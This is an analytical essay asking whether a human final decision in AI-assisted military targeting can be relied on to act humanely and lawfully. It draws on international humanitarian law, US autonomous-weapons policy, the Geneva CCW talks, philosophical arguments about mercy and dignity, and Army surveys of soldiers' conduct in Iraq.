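# Can a human making the final decision in war be relied on to act humanely and follow the law?

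## What is the human final decision, and what does the law ask of the person who makes it?

The human final decision is the last approval a person gives before an attack in war. The final decision-maker may be a commander at headquarters, an operator at a drone console or, for a few strikes, a head of state. The idea drew wide attention once armed forces began using artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, because governments and companies respond to worries about such software by pointing to the person who approves the attack.

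How much comfort a human final decision gives depends partly on what the person decides and partly on the law that binds them. That law is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, and it governs conduct within a war. A separate body of law determines whether a state had the right to start the war. Soldiers on both sides have the same duties under IHL, regardless of whether their state had that right.

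### One air strike, from intelligence to damage assessment

In an invented but ordinary case, an air force wants to destroy enemy rockets stored in a warehouse at the edge of a town. American doctrine divides such an operation into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results, and other NATO forces work in much the same way.

Before anyone has heard of the warehouse, political leaders set the aims of the war. A senior commander turns them into objectives, such as ending the rocket fire, and issues rules of engagement, which set out when the force may shoot. Staff keep a list of hospitals, schools and places of worship that are normally off limits. There may also be a civilian casualty limit. A strike expected to kill more civilians than the limit needs approval from someone of higher rank.

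Intelligence analysts then overhear a telephone call about a delivery, and satellite images from several nights show lorries backing up to the warehouse. The analysts write a target file with the coordinates, the building's function, how sure they are of that function, and how its loss would affect the enemy. A second team reviews the file and checks the location against the no-strike list. At a regular meeting, staff officers rank the warehouse against other candidates.

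Weapons specialists choose a bomb, a fuse, a direction of approach and a time of attack, and they estimate the harm to civilians. Roughly speaking, they draw a circle around the aim point to show how far the blast and fragments can reach, mark the buildings inside it, and estimate how many people are likely to be in them at that time. Part of that estimate comes from tables of how many people buildings of that kind usually hold, and nobody has gone to the buildings to check.

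A military legal adviser, a lawyer who advises commanders on whether an attack is lawful, may then review the file. The commander with authority over this kind of target hears a briefing, asks questions, and says yes, no or not yet. If the casualty estimate exceeds the limit, the file goes to a more senior commander.

Planners now assign the target to an aircraft. The crew receive coordinates, a weapon and a time, and can drop a satellite-guided bomb through solid cloud. They can still call off the attack, and the law requires them to if it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful, for example because a wedding party has filled the yard. But they cannot judge whether the warehouse holds rockets. Afterwards, analysts compare new images with the old ones and report whether the building has collapsed and whether it needs a second strike. Counting the dead from the air is harder because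 a collapsed roof hides the people under it.

In this strike, the commander gives the last approval, perhaps a day before the bomb falls. In what doctrine calls dynamic targeting, the last approval comes much later. For example, a drone crew follows a lorry it has just found while a commander watches the same video, and the clearance to fire comes minutes or seconds before the missile is launched.

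Either way, other people have already settled most of the question. They have chosen whom to listen to and which bomb to use, identified the building, and estimated how many neighbours the bomb is likely to kill. The commander can reject any of this, but would need a reason, which would usually have to come from the same file. Suppose the rockets were moved out a week ago and a displaced family moved in. Unless somebody looks again, the mistake will go uncorrected through the ranking, the casualty estimate, the legal review and the approval, because each step relies on the analysts' description of the building.

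### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers describe a person's place in this chain with the image of a loop.

With a human in the loop, no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine picks and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun works this way in its automatic mode. It detects and shoots at incoming missiles, and the crew can switch it off but may have only seconds to do so. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

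An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so both the Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy count. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) matches a human in the loop to the Pentagon's class of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and a human on the loop to its class of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest, and Tan's starting point is that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

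A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects. It does not fire weapons itself. In the warehouse strike, such software could have picked the building out of the satellite images, ranked it, proposed the bomb and estimated the deaths, and a human would still have been in the loop because the commander had to approve the strike.

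The phrase "human in the loop" indicates that somebody approved the attack, but not how long that person had, what they knew, or whether they could realistically have refused. Campaigners and many governments therefore prefer the term "meaningful human control", which requires the person to have enough information, time and authority for the approval to count as a real decision. There is still no agreement on how much is enough.

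### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the rules on attack more fully than any other treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the core of the three rules below as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A building becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. An air force may therefore bomb a warehouse while it holds rockets, but not a bakery merely because the baker supports the enemy.

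Proportionality forbids an attack on even a lawful military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If a warehouse holds a few old rifles and forty people sleep in the flats next door, a bomb that would bring down both buildings breaks the rule. If it holds rockets that the enemy is about to fire at a city, the answer is much less clear. The law gives no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, and experts disagree about how much harm is excessive.

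The third rule, precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. For the warehouse, that might mean watching it for one more day, using a smaller bomb, or striking when the flats are empty. It can also mean giving a warning, if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable under the conditions at the time, including military ones, so a force with spare drones must do more to check the target than a platoon under fire.

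Proportionality in particular compares the harm a commander should have expected with the advantage the commander anticipated. The number of people killed is at most evidence of what the commander should have foreseen. Courts therefore judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who in 1944 ordered the devastation of the Norwegian province of Finnmark in the mistaken belief that Soviet troops were close behind. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg thought the destruction may well have been unnecessary, but it acquitted Rendulic on that charge, though not on others, because the danger had looked real to him at the time.

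Later judges stated the test more strictly. In its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. This test applies even if the commander chose not to look at that information.

The approval that led to the deaths of the family in the warehouse may have been entirely lawful if the file was convincing, the checks were as thorough as conditions allowed and the commander had no sign of the mistake. Compliance with the law is a standard for the decision, so it cannot guarantee the outcome.

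Subordinates also bear responsibility, since they must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality is obvious to an ordinary soldier. The protocol does not require a human to approve each attack. Its drafters assumed that people would make the decisions. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on people, not on the weapons they use, but this leaves open how close to the attack the person must be.

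### What American policy requires

The best-known national policy on that question is the US Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's requirement of "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force can be met without a human in the loop. A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding to send a Harpy-like weapon into a certain area for a certain hour, knowing what it will attack there, without ever seeing the individual target. In earlier international talks, American delegates defended the word "appropriate" for this flexibility, arguing that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software,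 training, and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. It bans no class of autonomous weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. It also noted that the new text replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the change came from the department's style guide and was not intentional. That explanation is plausible enough, and the vagueness of "appropriate" matters much more than the change of verb.

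The directive also covers less than people tend to assume. It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and, more broadly, autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". That last exclusion would seem to include software that recommends targets to a headquarters and controls no weapon. If so, the American rule that people cite most often about humans and military AI has little bearing on a human's decision to approve what a program has suggested.

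The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The paragraph ordering the rewrite mentions the chain of command and the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems, but leaves open whether the update must keep the clause on human judgment. Elsewhere the memorandum calls for controllable AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which describes a person on the loop.

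Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could put American and allied troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published at the time of the order. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so it is worth checking that the 2023 wording is still current before relying on it.

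Some in Congress want to pin the phrase down by statute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill under which every system would have to:

- allow supervision by human operators, and give them adequate monitoring data
- include a way to intervene or stop the system, with fail-safes for manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets
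- operate in compliance with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The records would help an investigator a great deal. But even this stricter version requires supervision and a way to stop the machine, without requiring a person to approve each target in advance.

Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations for the human role, all based on the same law, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Britain's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as open to interpretation as the American one.

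### The talks in Geneva

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing an international rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the type of instrument (United Nations, 2025). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and the question of what to do next went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November.

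The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but it did not agree to negotiate a treaty and put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that most participating governments thought existing law was not made for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing IHL covers these weapons.

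The usual figure for the size of the majority is 98 states, which comes from the Stop Killer Robots coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim than the headline.

The wording was weakened over the last two days, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Early in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it done in one year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft contained only a mandate to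 "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Løvold, who plainly wanted a treaty, regards the outcome as a defeat and thinks states that want rules will have to seek them elsewhere. The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward". That is partly fair, because the experts' mandate has moved from elements of an instrument to an instrument itself. But each party can still veto the text and any move to make it binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). It wants those rules to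 preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

Even a binding text might not cover much of the problem. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, provisionally characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A program that proposes a warehouse as a target to a commander, who then approves the strike, does not fit that description.

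## Why is a human final decision thought to be reassuring?

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty find it much easier to agree that a human should be involved. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the American account of their talks in a television interview the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI. In the same interview he put it more narrowly: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

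Those are different commitments. One covers any military decision and the other only major operations, and a single air strike on a warehouse may well not count as major. "Involved" also requires little, since it would include an analyst who only typed in the coordinates. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. That aim is broader and not specifically about weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

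AI companies offer the same reassurance. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has told the Pentagon that it will not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which Fortune (2026) describes as its "red lines". In June 2026 an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the American missile strike that had killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and did not know what role Claude had played. But according to Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026), he said the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus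 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Amodei's answer may well be correct about which of Anthropic's rules applied, because software that recommends targets to a person is not an autonomous weapon. But it is less convincing as reassurance, because Amodei did not know what the software had contributed and so could not know how much was left for the person to decide.

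### The argument in five premises

None of these speakers explained why a person's approval should reassure anyone. A full version of the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The person who decides is disposed to act humanely, or at least lawfully.
2. That person can judge what the law permits in the attack at hand.
3. They have enough information and time to make the judgement.
4. They are free to refuse.
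5. They will have to answer for the result.

If all of this is true, an attack that a person has approved will usually be humane, or lawful, or both.

These are factual claims about particular people in particular armies, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. In the warehouse strike, the commander may have been decent, well trained in the law, free to refuse and sure to face questions afterwards, but the displaced family still died because nobody had told the commander that the rockets were gone.

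The list also combines two arguments that work quite differently. One relies on the good intentions of a humane person who has an accurate picture of the target and is free to refuse. Legal training and courts matter little in this argument, because a soldier who does not want to kill a child doesn't need to look up the rule of distinction.

The other argument relies on legal process and does not require the commander to be kind. A commander who despises the enemy population may still cancel a strike because a military legal adviser has objected and a prosecutor might later read the file. This works only if the adviser dares to object, investigators can get the records, and a court is willing to convict its own country's officers.

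Good intentions and legal process can each make up for some of the other's failures. A court can deter a cruel commander, and a decent commander may hold back where the law is vague or no prosecutor will investigate. But the two are likely to fail together, because a government that wants an enemy population to suffer will tend to appoint commanders who share that wish and is unlikely to prosecute them for acting on it.

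Even if each condition is fairly likely to hold, all four will hold together less often than one might expect. If a commander understands the law in nine attacks out of ten, and is equally likely to have the facts, be free to refuse and expect to answer for the result, all four conditions would hold in only about two attacks out of three, assuming they are independent. The true share would be somewhat higher because failures tend to occur together. A commander in a hurry, for example, has both less information and less room to refuse.

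Some people hope only that a person will notice when the machine has malfunctioned. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), who both teach international law, find this hope in much of the writing on human control, along with the view that keeping a human in the chain leaves somebody to hold responsible. Their own case for human control does not depend on either idea.

### Three meanings of "the interests of humanity"

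People who trust a human to act in the interests of humanity may take "humanity" to mean mercy, a legal principle or the good of mankind.

Mercy here means sparing someone whom the law allows you to kill. The best-known example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and the man was a hundred yards away, but also because he did not feel like it. He had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". The philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with several others about what he calls naked soldiers, and stresses that the rules of war would have allowed the shot in every case.

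Lawyers also speak of a principle of humanity, which underlies the detailed rules of IHL and is weighed against military necessity. Its most famous expression is the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty rule covers a situation. Lawyers disagree about how much legal effect it has.

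No explicit rule of international humanitarian law requires soldiers to capture an enemy fighter whom they may lawfully kill. But in guidance issued in 2009, the Red Cross derived a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets, from the principles of humanity and military necessity. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected this duty. They also warn that military lawyers could use the same method to derive new freedoms from necessity, such as attacking a militant group's finances or withholding consent to relief operations.

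In the widest sense, acting humanely means serving the good of mankind rather than that of one's own side. People who use the word this way often have in mind Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. International humanitarian law largely leaves aside whether a side is fighting for the good of mankind, because if aggressors had fewer rights, each side would call the other the aggressor and feel free to ignore the rules.

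These meanings can differ from one another and from what the law requires. Suppose a ceasefire will begin at noon, and at eleven a commander approves a strike on a barracks full of sleeping conscripts. The conscripts are enemy combatants, they have not surrendered, and no civilians live nearby. On the usual reading of IHL, the commander may bomb them, though doing so would certainly not be merciful. A lawyer who accepted the Red Cross's guidance might object that killing them no longer serves any real military purpose, but most armed forces would not think that made the strike illegal.

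An artillery officer in an invading army presents the opposite problem. She checks every target twice, waits for civilians to leave, and holds her fire when she sees enemy soldiers bathing in a river. She is merciful and follows IHL, but each lawful shot helps her country conquer its neighbour. The crime of aggression applies to the leaders who plan and direct such a war, so a court would have nothing to charge her with, though the people she helps to conquer may not feel that her conduct served humanity.

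Concern for mankind can also lead someone to break the law. A commander may believe that burning one city would frighten the enemy into surrender and save more lives than it took. IHL still forbids the attack, because the rule of distinction has no exception for attacking civilians in order to save more lives.

The phrase "humanely or lawfully" in the first premise covers very different decision-makers. If the decision-maker only follows the law, the conscripts die and the invasion stays on schedule. A decision-maker who acts on a personal view of what serves mankind could be much more dangerous.

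### Permission to kill is not a duty to kill

Shany and Shereshevsky make the best case for a human final decision that does not depend on humans being good at following the law. They accept, for the sake of argument, that machines may come to apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions at least as well as soldiers do, but they still think it would matter that a person can hold fire.

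The argument starts from the structure of international humanitarian law (IHL), which consists largely of prohibitions and permissions. IHL forbids attacks on civilians and permits attacks on enemy combatants, but it does not oblige anyone to attack a target merely because it is lawful. A soldier's own army may order the attack and punish a refusal, but the duty to obey comes from the state and its military law.

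In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. Armies actually do less harm than this, because they spare some people whom they could lawfully have killed. People hold back out of moral scruple, pity, hope of reconciliation after the war, or for reasons they could not put into words.

A weapon that attacked every lawful target it found would kill as many of those soldiers as the law allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 200 enemy soldiers in a sector, all of them lawful targets. Human troops kill 80 of them, hold fire on the rest for various reasons, and unlawfully kill ten civilians. A flawless machine kills all 200 soldiers and no civilians. It has broken no law, but it has killed 110 more people than the troops did. Someone who cares mainly about civilians might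 still prefer the machine, but it is hardly obvious that the war has become more humane.

Shany and Shereshevsky's other argument is about dignity. As long as a soldier makes the decision, the soldier may refuse to pull the trigger, perhaps out of compassion or perhaps on an impulse nobody could have predicted. They value the fact that the outcome stays open, both for the soldier and for the person targeted, who can at least hope. They do not claim that soldiers' impulses are usually kind, so their argument allows that soldiers also act from anger and hatred. They quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says machines lack "the ability to do otherwise", and connect this with Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is partly the author of his or her own life. If machines fought the whole battle, they argue, nobody on the battlefield would have any say in how it went.

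They accept that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced harm and suffering, so they present it as a reason to hold such weapons to a higher standard, not as a case for an absolute ban. The argument would also weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back where the law allowed an attack. They see few signs that states plan to do this, and they worry that a machine that imitated human restraint might also imitate human revenge.

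The second caveat seems more serious than they allow. Much of the restraint in modern war comes from rules of engagement, civilian casualty limits and a shortage of bombs, rather than from a last-minute change of heart. A state could program the first two into a machine as rules stricter than the law requires, without imitating human feeling.

The argument about the gap between what is lawful and what is humane also depends on people actually holding fire. If a commander approves every lawful target that the staff propose, the human decision adds no restraint beyond what the law requires.

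The dignity argument does not have this problem, but only because its standard is so low. Shany and Shereshevsky apply it to decision-support systems and conclude that a person who defers to the software still has the formal capacity to override it, which is enough for their argument even if the choice falls short of meaningful human control. An officer who had approved a thousand recommendations in a row would meet this standard. They acknowledge that their claim is narrow, and they leave the accuracy of such systems, and whether people can check them, to others.

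### Judgement and dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects to automated killing on different grounds. He considers human judgement part of what makes something a system of justice. Shany and Shereshevsky quote his statement that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." He reasons from the courtroom, where a defendant has a right to have a person consider whether the rule fits the case. A machine would not satisfy that right even if it made fewer errors. If a program could tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, Asaro would have it advise the soldier, which is roughly what decision-support systems are supposed to do.

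The comparison with a court is limited. An enemy conscript gets no hearing or appeal, and he need not have done anything wrong, because the law allows an attack on him as a member of the enemy's armed forces. The duty to consider the case before acting does carry over, and it matters most for proportionality, because no formula can replace the judgment of the person who decides.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, focused on the person who dies. He wrote that a machine is "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision, even if it is more accurate. He therefore thought a human should decide afresh each time. Someone attacked by a machine, he argued, "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot make even a futile appeal to the enemy's humanity.

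Heyns based this on the right to life in human rights law, which he read as a right to a life with dignity. The UN Human Rights Committee, on which he and Shany both sat, accepted that reading in its 2019 General Comment 36. The committee said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless they have established that their use conforms with the right to life.

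The main critic of these views is Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so when it kills, those people have decided to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky also find it hard to say what separates a programmer who enables a lawful attack from a soldier who fires at coordinates sent by a distant headquarters.

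Heller is only half right, because a programmer decides to attack a kind of target, whereas Heyns wanted somebody to decide about each particular person. But much ordinary human warfare also fails Heyns's test. The commander who approves the warehouse strike decides about a building described in a file, and a guard inside has no more chance to plead for mercy than he would if a robot attacked him. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller cites, asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aircraft might in principle have shown mercy.

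### Does compassion make war more humane?

Human Rights Watch has called compassion a key safeguard against the killing of civilians. Heller offers three replies. He also expects machines to eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, but the replies are worth considering even for someone who doubts that.

Heller first replies that compassion has nothing to do with compliance. He considers Asaro clearly wrong to claim that IHL explicitly requires combatants to apply compassion. Deliberately killing a civilian is always unlawful, whatever the soldier feels, and no rule requires a soldier to spare an enemy combatant unless that combatant has been captured, is surrendering or is too badly wounded to fight. Heller seems to be right about the law. But Shany and Shereshevsky start from the same premise. They value mercy precisely because the law does not demand it, so Heller's reply does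 not answer their argument.

Heller next argues that compassion does less good in combat than stress, anger and other negative emotions do harm. He points out that most modern warfare is remote. Compassion makes no difference when a bombardier is at 25,000 feet or a soldier is firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away, and little difference when a drone operator sees people as smudges on a screen. It also cannot prevent mistakes. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 per cent of those in Afghanistan. He then contrasts the civilians whom compassionate soldiers spare with those whom soldiers kill on purpose. The Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing, listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

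The figures on misidentification are the strongest evidence here. A kind commander who mistakes a wedding for a militia can still bomb it. This counts against any reassurance based on good intentions, whether or not AI is involved.

The comparison with massacres is weaker because there are no matching figures for how often soldiers let someone live, which leaves no body and usually no report. Heller also cites figures from Vietnam, where about 90 per cent of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat, to show that sparing a combatant is rare. But whether soldiers fire back in a battle is a poor guide to whether they would shoot a man whose trousers were falling down. Drone crews sometimes follow one person for days, so the smudges they see may be more recognisable than Heller suggests.

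Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that a soldier might refuse an order to kill civilians, while a machine would obey. Heller responds that engineers could build in a ban on attacking anyone the machine identifies as a civilian, which no operator or commander could override. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed that changing such core rules should require special permission from two people. This would help against a rogue officer, but much less against a government that wanted the massacre, because that government would also control the permissions. It might need only a few willing people to kill civilians with an army of machines, whereas it would need many with an army of people.

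Heller's last reply is that mercy can have bad results. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They debated whether to shoot him, then scared him away instead. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to execute prisoners or murder civilians. If enough soldiers refused to kill when the law allowed it, their side would lose the war, which is good if that side is the aggressor but bad if it is defending itself.

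The sergeant had a point about the trenches, and even Leveringhaus, who defends mercy, thinks it is inappropriate towards a genocidal militia on its way to a massacre. But the more general worry, that a spared enemy may fight again, would also count against taking prisoners, who may escape or go home in an exchange and fight again. IHL still requires soldiers to accept a surrender. Soldiers also don't know that the man they spare will do harm, since he may never hit anyone or may surrender the following week.

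Heller's remark about aggressors is harder to answer, because it shows that mercy towards an enemy soldier can conflict with the good of mankind. But it offers soldiers little practical guidance. Soldiers on both sides tend to believe that their own country is defending itself, so if they showed mercy only when they thought they were fighting for the aggressor, hardly any would show it.

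## Do soldiers and commanders want to follow the law and spare civilians?

Human decisions make war more merciful only if the people making them would rather not kill. Stories like Orwell's show that such people exist, but not how common they are. In 2006, the US Army tried to find out by adding questions on battlefield ethics to its regular survey of the mental health of troops in Iraq, at the request of the American commander there.

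### What American troops in Iraq told the Army

A team led by Colonel Carl Castro of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research ran an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006. The Army released the results in May 2007 as *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), usually known as MHAT IV.

Wood (2007), in *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, reported for the military's own news service that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* states that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half would have reported a comrade for mistreating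 a civilian.

About one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants, which the Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), defines as unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives somewhat higher figures for the soldiers alone: 13 per cent had damaged property, 6 per cent had hit or kicked someone, and 37 per cent had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces. It is not clear why the two counts differ.

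The 53 per cent of soldiers who did not agree with the statement on dignity must include some who had no firm view, or who were thinking of civilians who hid bombs for the insurgents. Soldiers answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so anyone who chose the midpoint counts as not agreeing. The group who would not promise to report a comrade must be similarly mixed.

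The figures on conduct may well be too low. People tend to understate their own misdeeds, even anonymously, and the phrase "when it was not necessary" left each soldier to judge what was necessary. None of the published questions on conduct covered killing. When the Army released the results, its acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said it was normal to have such thoughts about torture after seeing friends injured, and the troops were not acting on them. She may have been right about torture, but one in ten troops had admitted to lesser abuse.

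The sample also limits the conclusions. The Army repeated the survey in 2007 with almost the same method, and the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) describes the weaknesses of both surveys. The teams mostly surveyed companies that did the fighting, because those soldiers were at the highest risk of trauma. Local leaders and medical staff picked the soldiers, largely by who was free that day. Nobody had validated the ethics questions. The results therefore cannot give a rate for the roughly 138,000 American soldiers then in Iraq, or for soldiers in general. They are better evidence of which soldiers within these units were most likely to misbehave.

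The 2007 results were much the same as those from 2006. After adjustment for sex, rank and time in Iraq, the share of soldiers who had insulted civilians went from 35 to 33 per cent, and the share who had hit or kicked one went from 5 to 6 per cent. Unnecessary damage to property rose from 11 to 14 per cent, just short of statistical significance. The one clear improvement was that fewer soldiers said their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to get the job done. More soldiers thought their ethics training had been adequate, but soldiers were no more willing to report a comrade.

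### How people who accept the rules come to break them

The Red Cross has twice commissioned research on why fighters break the law. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004) drew on a survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones, and on questionnaires from about a hundred current or former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) reported on research with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers, and on armed groups in Colombia, Mali and South Sudan. It describes the work on soldiers as the first known survey of its kind, which seems to overlook the American surveys.

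Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that people in very different countries accepted the basic rules of war, whether they gave religious or secular reasons. They disagreed about harder cases, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. People who had taken a side were more willing to excuse violations, and combatants have nearly always taken a side. So most fighters probably want some limits on war, but less firmly when those limits protect people on the other side.

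Anger and loss are the most obvious reasons for breaking the rules. In the 2006 survey, troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard likewise concluded that fighters who had suffered violence or humiliation were inclined to break the law soon afterwards. Among civilians, by contrast, support for applying the rules was stronger when a war had harmed more of the people around them.

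Warner and colleagues used a survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq in 2008 to try to separate the effect of combat from that of mental illness. The odds that a soldier had mistreated civilians or their property rose by about 7% with each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure, so they nearly doubled with ten more points. After adjusting for combat exposure, the study found no effect of post-traumatic stress. But only 28 soldiers admitted such mistreatment, and only eight of those had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

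Combat cannot be the whole explanation either. Between the 2006 and 2007 surveys, the adjusted share of soldiers who had been attacked or ambushed fell from 66 to 52 per cent, but soldiers' treatment of civilians did not improve.

Loyalty to the group can also make soldiers more or less likely to follow the law. Soldiers fight largely for the esteem of the people next to them, and Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard cite military research that found these bonds were often stronger than those between married couples. A soldier who would risk death for a comrade is unlikely to report that comrade to an investigator. David Petraeus, who commanded in Iraq when the 2006 figures came out, wrote to his troops that "we must not let our bonds prevent us from speaking up", as Wood reported.

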